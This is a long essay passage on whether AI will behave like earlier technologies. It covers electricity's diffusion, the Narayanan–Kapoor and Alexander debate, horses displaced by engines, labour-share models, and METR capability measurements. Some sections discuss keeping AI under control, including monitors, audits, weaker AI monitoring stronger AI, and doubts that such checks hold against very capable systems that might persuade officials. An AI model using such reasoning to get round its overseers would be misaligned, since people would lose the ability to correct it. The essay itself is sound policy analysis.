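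The law was also slow to adapt to the internet, though with less deadly results. In 1992, in a case about a mail-order firm, the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Amazon began selling books online in 1995, and online shops benefited from the same rule. The court dropped it only in 2018, after ordinary shops had competed for 23 years with sellers who often charged no tax.

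### What made adaptation possible

People adapted to these machines partly because they had time. Forty years, about the length of a working life, passed between the first power stations and the surge of the 1920s. Owners could wait for old factories to wear out before replacing them, and many workers could finish their careers in the trade they had learned. But even twenty years is plenty if harm builds up slowly, and too little if it arrives all at once. Time was also not enough by itself, since it didn't help the horses that engines replaced.

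People also directed the machines. A motor turned whatever loom someone had connected to it, and a car went where its driver steered. When something went wrong, there was usually someone close to the cause to retrain, fine or sue, such as a driver, an owner or a manufacturer. Licensing and liability depend on people directing machines in this way, so both would be harder to apply to a system that chose its own steps.

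Adaptation also depended on people being able to correct their errors after the harm was done. A car crash kills a few people, and others can study the wreck. In 2010 American share prices suddenly collapsed in the Flash Crash, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. New curbs followed, such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Learning this way is cruel to the people harmed. It works as long as no single failure is too large to recover from, so it would not work for a machine whose first serious failure was irreversible.

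Laws turned these lessons into habits, often against companies' wishes. American steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment companies all went through periods of competing by neglecting safety, because workers and customers suffered most of the harm. Regulation shifted that burden to the companies. This required courts and inspectors who could identify and punish those responsible, and a public willing to pay a little more for meat or a steamboat trip.

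Once people had adapted, they could not go back. No large city could now switch off its electricity, because its water pumps, hospitals, lifts, telephones and payments would stop. This dependence built up through decisions that each saved money, without anyone setting out to make electricity indispensable. In factories, for example, once roofs no longer had to carry line shafts, firms built lighter ones that could not have held the old shafts if anyone had wanted them again.

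This dependence on electricity weakens the claim that people could in principle undo what they come to regret, because they can no longer do without electricity, even if they can change how they make it. The dependence isn't domination, since a power station makes no decisions and the people who run the grid can repair it, regulate it or replace coal with wind. But if people depended this much on a machine that made its own decisions, they might lose control without any takeover.

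### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will follow much the same course. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They present this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction and a piece of advice, which makes it somewhat hard to test, because events can't disprove advice as they can a prediction. They don't claim to predict what comes after the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but still under human control.

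Their main point is that people wrongly treat progress in AI as one process when it is several. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Innovation turns a method into a product, and this is the progress that customers see. Diffusion is the spread of the product through society, which may require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only invention. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, uses programming as his example. The language model is the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Diffusion begins with a few individuals using it to make simple apps, and much later everyone might have custom software.

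Each step has limits that slow it. Researchers tend to focus on fashionable ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and new ideas have a harder time getting attention in fields that publish a great many papers. Researchers also need computing power, which costs money. These limits on research are the weakest, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold without them.

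Turning a method into a product is slower because a system has to be reliable as well as capable. AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with the work behind Waymo's self-driving cars, which has taken about twenty years because engineers have had to test each stage in painstaking field trials. Much of what an organisation knows is also not written down, so a system cannot simply read it. Society also limits experiments with people, such as trials of drugs or economic policies, which slows any progress that depends on them.

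New technology spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, in fields such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of the programs still used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals learned why caution makes sense from a tool that the software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on someone having already suspected an infection.

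Some researchers distrust exam results as a guide to how AI will affect the economy, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to matter least to a profession. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam tests the recall and application of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, but it measures little of the skill needed to prepare a case, where reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy.

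The argument is weakest where it infers the future from the past. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This seems logically right. The dynamo spread slowly because people had to redesign each factory around it. A machine that could do the redesign would remove part of that delay, but someone would still have to pay for a new building.

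### How fast is AI spreading?

People can already check how fast AI is spreading, but the two sides interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent within three years of their first mass-market release. But most people used AI so rarely that it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours, and computers were expensive, while a chatbot could be free. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, by a fair measure, AI may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer.

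They returned to this in September 2025, in a guide to their essay published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, they write, but its diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI gave its chatbot ChatGPT "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day.

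Later events partly undercut that figure. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a switch that chose the thinking model automatically, and use of such models rose sharply without users having to learn anything. In the factories, the slow part was people working out how to use the new machine. OpenAI avoided some of that delay with a software update, but no electrical company could have rearranged its customers' machines in the same way.

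The guide also plays down a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the early users were curious people and that the number had only doubled a year later. But by October 2025, OpenAI was reporting about 800 million weekly users, so growth had continued after the early rush. That figure does not measure how much people rely on ChatGPT, since a weekly user may ask for just one recipe a week.

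Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question asked. Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer who works with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a survey in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association, which found that most doctors used AI of some kind, often to transcribe their notes, but only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services. In late 2025 it began asking about any business function, and the share that said yes jumped from around a tenth to more than a sixth, though firms' actual use could hardly have changed that much in a few weeks.

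Many people use AI, and their number has grown quickly, but the evidence from 2024 and 2025 does not show that most organisations had rebuilt their work around it. They resembled the factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts. This is consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early stage of much faster adoption, because the figures for electric drive also looked modest in 1899.

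Narayanan and Kapoor grant that users now have less time to adjust. People who took up the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it, because they had to wait for computers to become affordable and then for connections to become fast enough to be very useful. With AI, everyone gets each new ability on the day of its release and has to decide at once whether to use it. They think this speeds up diffusion only slightly but makes it feel much faster than it is.

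### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control

Slow diffusion gives people time but does not by itself keep them in charge. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument that people can stay in charge, based on power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent.

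They accept that centaur chess is a counterexample, which they explain by saying that chess rewards very fast calculation and most real work does not. Where people do need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part and keep the whole system under human control. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because chance limits how well anyone can do. But speed explains only part of what happened in chess. Leela won through better judgement, and machines could win that way in other fields too.

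People can keep control of AI without approving its every step. Narayanan and Kapoor think requiring such approval would fail, because people would either approve steps without checking them or lose business to competitors that didn't require approval. They prefer methods that engineers already use on other dangerous systems. Auditors can examine a system before anyone relies on it, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves unusually. Designers can make it stop when it passes a safety threshold, give it access only to what a task requires, and make its actions reversible where possible. A simpler, more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one. As machines take over other tasks, more and more human work would consist of supervising them and specifying what they should do, much as factory work shifted from handling materials to tending machinery.

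They expect the market to support this because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of four large companies and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose early approach to safety was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits, but nobody yet knew how much its attitude to safety would cost it. Four companies are a small sample. Regulators could also take away their licences because the cars drove on public roads in full view, whereas an AI system used inside its maker's own offices is much harder for outsiders to inspect.

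Because they trust ordinary control, they also want governments to focus on resilience, meaning the ability to absorb shocks and recover, and they oppose drastic action against superintelligence. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that their case against drastic measures does not extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes or job losses. Their own account of cars and steamboats treats these laws as part of how a technology becomes normal.

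### Alexander's reply

The most detailed answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Alexander wrote on the group's behalf. He denies that cautious institutions set the pace of adoption. Hospitals took years to buy sepsis software, but doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT on their own, often without asking anyone. They could do this without first redesigning a building because a language model is general and somewhat like a person, so using one resembles consulting an assistant.

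Alexander thinks the early users who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and the armed forces. The laboratories are experts in using AI, face little regulation and adopt their own newest models at once. Those models could speed up research into the next ones, which could speed it up further, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that this would involve no single dramatic moment, but thinks continuous progress could still be dangerously fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

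Some of his evidence is thin, such as a suspicion that White House staff used a chatbot to work out tariff rates, which the government denies. His firmer evidence includes a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay because, they say, it involves secret capabilities and needs its own analysis. This is a large omission from an argument about keeping control, since armies have strong reasons to adopt AI before their rivals do.

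On the speed limits, Alexander asks how a teenager can learn to drive in a few months, sometimes after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, when Waymo needed two decades. He answers that people learn more from each hour of experience. If AI systems learned as efficiently, much of the delay from road testing might disappear. Safety regulators might still require long trials of their own, even though they license teenagers after a short test.

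He also doubts that forecasting has reached its ceiling. An observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but by 2010 researchers had found amateurs who beat them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the AI as Normal Technology guide that this is their own point, because people improved with training and better tools and will improve further with AI. Both sides could be right about the past. They disagree about whether people will always have something to add to the machine, and the history of human-computer chess teams gives some reason to doubt that they will.

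Alexander accepts that audits and monitoring are useful, but only at an early stage, while AI is roughly as capable as people. He compares them with ordinary computer security, where a good password keeps out a common criminal but not a national intelligence service determined to get in. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure that their own staff are loyal, and he thinks people will need the same assurance about very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system could not remove the limits on its power by improving its own design, because those limits lie largely in laws, institutions and the physical world. This is true of a building permit, but it is less clear for a computer network or for officials whom the system might persuade.

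The two sides are partly arguing about different senses of coexistence. The slow history of electricity is good evidence about wages and jobs, because those depend on what the average employer does. But control may depend on what the boldest laboratory or army does, which is hard to infer from averages. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in the guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

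## What cars and tractors did to horses

People learned to live with cars as drivers, passengers and pedestrians. Horses had done much of the same work, and cars replaced most of them. Anyone who compares AI with the car therefore has to decide whether people will use AI to do their work, as drivers use cars, or whether AI will do the work without them, as cars did without horses.

Farmers and hauliers gave up horses once engines did the same work for less. The engines made no decisions, so they didn't dominate the horses. This history therefore doesn't contradict the claim that none of the earlier machines came to dominate people, but it is a warning that a worker can lose a living to a machine with no goals.

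### How many horses there were

For most of the nineteenth century, the number of horses grew as new machines spread. The economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. The economist Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), puts the 1840 number at 4.3 million. By that figure, the rise was about fivefold by 1900 and sixfold by the peak some fifteen years later. By 1960 only about 3 million were left.

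Writers put the fall in US horse and mule numbers at 80, 85 or 88 per cent, depending mainly on the dates they choose. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, lists 21.5 million horses and mules in 1900, 26.5 million in 1915, 4.3 million in 1955 and 3.1 million in 1960. The fall is 80 per cent from 1900 to 1955, about 86 per cent from 1900 to 1960, and 88 per cent from 1915 to 1960. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the 88 per cent figure next to their total for 1900, but it matches the fall from 1915.

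Some counts also leave out mules. A blog post, The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013), gives a peak of 21.4 million farm horses in 1915 and 10.8 million at the start of 1939. Comparing that peak with the 3.1 million of 1960 again gives a fall of about 86 per cent, but only the 1960 figure includes mules.

Horses disappeared from towns first. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), a history of the American tractor, reports that the number of horses living off farms fell from about 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924.

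### Why railways helped horses and engines did not

Railways replaced horse-drawn coaches but created more work for horses overall. Early in 1830, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. A railway opened that year, and by 1833 only one coach was left. But the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because trains carried far more goods than the roads ever had, and horses had to haul those goods to and from the stations.

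Economists call a machine a substitute when it replaces a worker's labour and a complement when it makes that labour more valuable. The locomotive was a substitute for coach horses but a complement to horses as a whole. The internal combustion engine, by contrast, eventually took over nearly everything horses did. Lorries made the short trips from the station, cars and buses carried passengers, and tractors pulled ploughs. When one of these machines took over a task, horses had no other large task to move to.

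Horses lost their place when they began to earn less than their upkeep, even though they could still do useful work. Suppose a horse's feed, stable and care cost a dollar a day, and competition from lorries has cut what it earns from hauling to 80 cents. There is still work for the horse, but its owner loses 20 cents a day by keeping it. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that there was always some wage at which all of Britain's horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed. Even if people will always have useful work to do alongside better machines, as the theory of comparative advantage implies, that work may not pay enough to live on.

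Horses became cheaper to keep as their numbers fell, which should have helped those that remained. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that an adult farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. American farmers used 93 million acres to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million by 1960. They used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people, which helped lower crop prices, including the price of feed. The price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930.

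Cheaper feed was not enough to keep horses in work, partly because the crops they helped to grow also sold for less. The other costs of keeping a horse did not fall in the same way. A horse needs a stable and daily attention, and it eats even on days when it has no work. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that in 1944 tractors saved farmers 760 million hours of looking after animals, compared with the years around 1920.

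This matters for people because their wages could fall faster than the cost of living, particularly if housing and land stayed expensive. A common reassurance about AI is that it will make everything cheap, which would let people live on lower wages, but only if prices fell enough to match.

### Decades of working side by side

Horses and tractors shared American farms for about thirty years. In 1940, 53 per cent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, 19 per cent had both, and fewer than 5 per cent had only a tractor. An observer might reasonably have concluded that farms would keep using animals alongside tractors.

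Olmstead and Rhode give two reasons why this lasted so long. Early tractors could plough, but they were too big and clumsy to work between rows of growing crops, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. In 1915 a farming magazine promised that the tractor would simply take the heavy burdens off the horse's shoulders. Engineers then removed these limits. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between the rows and drive the implements it towed, and rubber tyres, which one maker introduced in 1932, made tractors good at hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

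The other reason was that horses became cheap. By 1925 a grown horse cost less than half what it had in 1915, after adjusting for inflation. Many earlier studies had found little difference between the costs of horses and tractors, and inferred that the two were closely matched. Olmstead and Rhode think this was a misreading, because the price of a living horse adjusts until the horse is worth using. The small differences in cost therefore showed only that the market for horses worked.

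They looked instead at whether people thought it worth raising another horse, by comparing the price of a grown horse with the cost of rearing a foal to the age of three. They were tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after a measure economists use for investment in new equipment. When the ratio fell by 10 per cent and stayed down, the number of foals relative to the total number of horses fell by roughly 7 to 9 per cent. Breeders had cut back sharply by the early 1920s, and by 1931 they were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to keep numbers steady.

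Farmers had largely chosen the tractor while they still had many horses. From the mid-1920s, except in the worst of the Depression, animals made up only 15 to 30 per cent of investment in new farm power. The average age of the remaining horses and mules rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12 in 1935. If human work went the same way, the number of people in jobs might be one of the last figures to change. The hiring and training of young people would probably change sooner.

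The animals that stayed on farms did less and less work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports a 1956 government survey in which two thirds of the farms still working horses or mules used them on fewer than ten days a year. Most of the decline in numbers before the late 1940s came from breeding fewer animals, and relatively few went to slaughter. Federally inspected slaughterhouses took 6 per cent of the animals that left farms in 1940 and 49 per cent in 1956, mostly for dog and cat food.

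The comparison with people fails here because a single owner decided whether a horse worked, ate and had foals, so a horse that was no longer needed for work could easily lose its life. Employers have no such power over people. A person who cannot earn a living may still have savings, a family or a pension, and can still have children.

### Leontief's prediction

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, made the horse a standard example in arguments about automation. He was already using it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on his testimony to Congress, to show an oddity in the usual measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If farmers bring in the same harvest with fewer horses each year, output per horse rises even as they get rid of horses. So a rise in output per worker doesn't prove that workers'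 jobs are safe.

He made the prediction in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). In it, he argued that machines had first replaced muscle, were now taking over mental work, and could in principle replace any worker who followed specific instructions. He concluded that human labour was "bound to diminish" in importance, as the labour of farm horses had before tractors eliminated it (passage reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). Elsewhere he added that a farmer could not have put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats. Pay cuts have the same limit, because workers cannot live on less than the cost of their upkeep.

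Unemployment has not risen as Leontief's comparison with horses implied. The blog Conversable Economist notes that the American rate was above 10 per cent from September 1982 to June 1983, when Leontief was writing, but fell to 5.5 per cent or less in several later periods. Median pay has not collapsed either, though after inflation it has risen little since 1979. The gap between high and low earners did grow. Leontief's own detailed modelling gave less cause for alarm than his analogy. In 1986 he and Duchin concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided that the economy met certain conditions.

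Leontief was wrong about the decades he was writing for, but it is less clear how much we can infer about AI from that. Someone who predicted in 1850 that machines would replace horses would also have been wrong for sixty years, because the locomotive could do only one of the horse's jobs. The computers of 1983 were similarly limited. However, no number of good years for workers can disprove a prediction with no date, so people who repeat Leontief's now should say what they would count as evidence against it.

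Tractors displaced people as well as horses. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 American farms needed at least 1.7 million fewer workers than they would have needed with horses, and that there were nearly a million fewer farms. Many of the people who left farming could work in factories, shops and offices, where tractors were no use, but horses had no comparable alternative. People fared better than horses largely because they could do many things a tractor could not, and a machine with general abilities would take away much of that advantage.

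### Owning, voting and wanting company

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think Leontief overlooked several differences between people and horses. They do not rely on the familiar argument that there will always be work because human wants are unlimited. Wants create jobs for people only if people do the work that satisfies them. People's demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century, but this did not create more work for horses.

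Unlike horses, people can own capital, such as shares, land and machines. Leontief had described an Iowa farm family who probably earned no more in wages than their predecessors had fifty years earlier but lived far better, because they owned the machinery that did the work. But most of their neighbours had left farming by then. Brynjolfsson and McAfee admit that ownership is very uneven, citing the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5 per cent of its wealth. If wages disappeared, capital would protect only the people who own enough to live on, and most people own too little.

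People can also vote to share the income from capital. Leontief had made this point in 1983, when he remarked that getting rid of horses caused no political trouble because "horses don't vote". Alaska's voters decided by two to one to set up a fund from the state's oil revenues, and in 2014 it paid each eligible resident $1,884. That is far too little to live on, so a payment that replaced wages would have to be many times larger. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that voters could revolt if they were ignored. These differences between people and horses are real, but they protect people's livelihood only as long as people keep political control. They are reasons to expect that someone would support people who could no longer earn, but not that people would go on earning.

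Human workers have an advantage over horses because people want other people's company. Diners return to a restaurant partly for the welcome, and students learn more from a teacher who inspires them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason human labour will not soon disappear, though they doubt it would provide enough work for everyone in the long run.

Albrecht is more confident. He argues that when a machine makes something cheap, people spend the money they save on other things, which in the past have involved a lot of human labour. Americans spent most of their money on goods in 1929 and now spend about two thirds of it on services. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of such shifts to people becoming richer and less than 25 per cent to changes in prices.

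Philip Trammell, whom Albrecht treats as his best opponent, expects this preference to fade. AI would keep inventing new things to buy, and each would compete with human services for people's money and time. He compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink once had half of the American soda market. Its share fell below 20 per cent as rivals and new varieties appeared, although plenty of people still liked it.

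Albrecht replies by supposing that people spend only 15 per cent of their money on things such as care for the elderly, surgery and live music, and that human labour accounts for at least 30 per cent of the value of those things. Workers would then receive at least 4.5 per cent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). He calls this the lowest possible figure, but that is true only if both guesses are right. If workers receive about 60 per cent now, the economy would have to become more than thirteen times as large for a 4.5 per cent share to match their present total pay.

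He also counts human labour as having collapsed only if human workers receive no money at all. That standard is too strict, because it implies that horse labour had not collapsed by 1956, when horses still pulled the plough on about 9 per cent of the acreage that American farms worked with the ordinary type of plough. For someone who needs to earn a living, the relevant threshold is whether their pay covers their upkeep.

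Horses did recover in a way that partly supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee. Kilby reports a survey that found 9.2 million horses in the United States in 2003, about a third of the number of horses and mules in 1915. Most were kept for riding, sport and company, uses for which customers want an actual horse. But those horses depend on owners who earn their money in other ways. If people lived by selling one another their company, the customers would likewise need some income from the automated part of the economy.

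### Were engines a special case?

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, thinks comparing people to horses fails because engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, while AI will not be a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces workers at the same rate in every task. If one machine does the work of ten programmers, it must also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Tabarrok says engines came close to this because they were about a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did. AI is more uneven. It might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists, and adding a human economist would then free AI systems for programming, where they are worth much more.

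The farm records do not support Tabarrok's account of engines. A tractor of 1920 was good at ploughing, poor at hauling and useless between rows of corn, so its advantage over a horse varied widely from task to task. By his reasoning, horses should have specialised in what the tractor did worst. Many did for twenty years, until tractors improved at those tasks too. Today's AI may likewise be uneven because it is at an early stage, and Tabarrok says he would worry if robots advanced enough to narrow the gap.

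His critics' deeper objection is that a machine with uneven abilities can still replace a worker completely. Horses could find their own way home, heal from injuries and reproduce, and no engine could do any of this. Farmers bought engines anyway, because another engine cost less than another horse for the work they wanted done. An employer choosing between a person and one more AI system would make the same comparison. Hiring a person to free an AI system for better work is worth the wage only while AI systems are scarce. If another copy of the system costs less than a person's upkeep, the employer can run that instead.

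Tabarrok's better argument is that people can use machines. A horse could not drive a tractor, and the amount it could plough in a day barely changed while the price of food fell. A farmer with a tractor grew far more than before, so he could make a good living even at lower prices. Tabarrok expects AI to raise people's output in a similar way. He grants that this doesn't guarantee higher wages, because the price of what people produce could fall by more than their output rises.

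Albrecht agrees that if AI became a perfect substitute for people, any cost advantage would be enough to replace them entirely. He doubts this will happen, because a job involves more than a list of tasks, and customers, managers and courts all have to accept the change. But a tractor made a farmer more valuable because it needed a driver. A worker who uses AI is in the farmer's position only as long as the worker adds at least their wage to the value of what the AI could produce alone.

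## Whether a machine with no fixed domain leaves room to adapt

People adapted to each earlier machine by moving to tasks it couldn't do, as farm workers did when tractors displaced them. The generality objection is that people could not adapt this way to a general machine, because it would leave few such tasks and could learn new ones about as fast as people thought of them.

The objection is only that displaced workers could no longer move into other work, but the reassurance that history gives about jobs depends mostly on that move. People might still adapt in some other way, for example by owning the machines, so the objection doesn't imply that they would starve or lose control. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) likewise contrasts earlier waves of automation, which left large areas of work to people or created new ones that took displaced workers back, with a general machine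 that might replace nearly all labour. The paper bases its model on the Marxist premise that only human labour creates new value, but the objection does not depend on that premise.

### Why new work has gone to people

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the standard account of how displaced workers find new work. They treat production as a range of tasks, each of which can be done by people or machines. Making and selling a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting and transport. When machines take over a task, workers' share of income falls, which is called the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. When someone invents a task that people do better than machines, workers' share rises again, which is called the reinstatement effect.

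In the simplest version of their model, the tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, with the newest at the top. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. If businesses can substitute one task for another moderately easily (technically, if the elasticity of substitution is 1), the share of income that goes to workers is

N − I.

Suppose N is 10 and I is 9.4, so that workers receive 60 per cent. Better machines raise I to 9.6, and the workers' share falls to 40 per cent. Then new kinds of work raise N to 10.2. The oldest tasks, between 9 and 9.2, drop out of use. People do the new tasks, and their share returns to 60 per cent.

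As American farmers replaced manual labour with horse-drawn reapers and harvesters between 1850 and 1910, the share of farm income that went to workers fell from 33 to 17 per cent. In industry, which was growing fast, the workers' share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent in 1890, because factories needed machinists, repairmen and managers. Between 1980 and 2015, about half of the growth in American employment was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed.

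Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate the size of the two effects. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour in the United States by about 0.48 per cent a year, and reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent. After 1987 displacement became stronger and reinstatement weaker, and together they reduced demand by 0.35 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over the thirty years to 2017. These estimates are indirect. The economists count rises in an industry's labour share that prices cannot explain as reinstatement, so they could mistake a gain in workers' bargaining power for new work. They also compare the results with separate measures of automation and new tasks. If the estimates are roughly right, new work stopped making up for lost work decades before anyone could plausibly call a machine general.

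Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people will get the new tasks, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. In their model, people have both an absolute advantage in newer tasks, which means doing them better, and a comparative advantage, which means giving up less to do them. They mention in a footnote that machines have the advantage in some new tasks, such as automated detection, and then set those aside. Their assumption is sensible for narrow machines, because someone has to notice a new task and usually does it by hand for some years before anyone builds a machine for it.

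Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same assumption in *The race between machines and humans* to answer Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. They argued that people have a comparative advantage in new and more complex activities, which horses did not have.

A general machine removes the assumption that people do new tasks first. In the earlier example, machines are at 9.6 and workers receive 40 per cent. New kinds of work again raise N to 10.2, but this time machines do the new tasks as soon as they appear, so workers stay at 40 per cent instead of returning to 60. People keep only the older tasks that machines have not yet reached, and inventing more work does not restore their share.

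In the original theory, set out in *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018), automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation and encourages people to create new tasks. But if machines become cheap enough relative to wages, the economy ends up automating every task. Full automation was therefore a possible outcome of the model well before the current systems existed.

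Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what would happen if machines could do every task. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do each kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. Automating a task may still not be worthwhile, because computing power is limited and may have better uses. Restrepo therefore separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. In his model, machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

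His model also describes how quickly people would have to adapt. If computing power is scarce, machines take over the least demanding tasks first, and workers move gradually to the others. If computing power is plentiful and only the methods are missing, machines can take over a task as soon as someone finds the method, and workers can lose income suddenly. The model assumes AGI, so these results are not evidence that anyone will build it.

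### The case against generality

Some critics deny that a general machine is possible. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, argues that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities rather than a single quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly thinks human intelligence is not general either, since it evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind built to do everything would do each thing worse than a specialised one. He adds that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at physical feats such as running and lifting, yet no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

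Kelly could be right about all of this without refuting the objection. A specialised machine may well beat a general one, but a worker's job depends on how the general machine compares with the worker. A general system that plays worse chess than Stockfish could still beat every person, and it could also run Stockfish.

Several machines could together take over people's work, as several kinds of engine took over the work of horses. Kelly is probably right that people will stay better than machines at some things, but this will help them earn a living only if someone pays for those things.

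Kelly's argument is stronger on timing. If AI remains a collection of specialised programs, someone has to build a new program for each new task, and people can do the work until then. Acemoglu and Restrepo's model works this way, and people could still adapt by moving to new tasks, as they did with earlier machines. Kelly also says that thinking alone cannot cure cancer, because researchers need experiments too. This limits how fast AI could transform medicine, but it doesn't settle whether people or AI would plan the experiments.

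Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, goes further in a journal article that calls general intelligence an unscientific myth. But the objection does not depend on that concept. Even machines with limits would leave workers few other jobs to move to if they could do most paid tasks better than people, or as well for less money, and could quickly learn most of the new tasks that appear each year.

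### What the tests of 2026 found

Kelly wrote that he could find no measure of AI's performance that showed exponential growth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since produced one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled people to do self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results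 on the rest.

The horizon of the best systems had been doubling about every four months, but by 2026 the tasks had become too easy to measure it well. METR can locate the 50 per cent point only if it has enough tasks that a system often fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection, raising the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger collection nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

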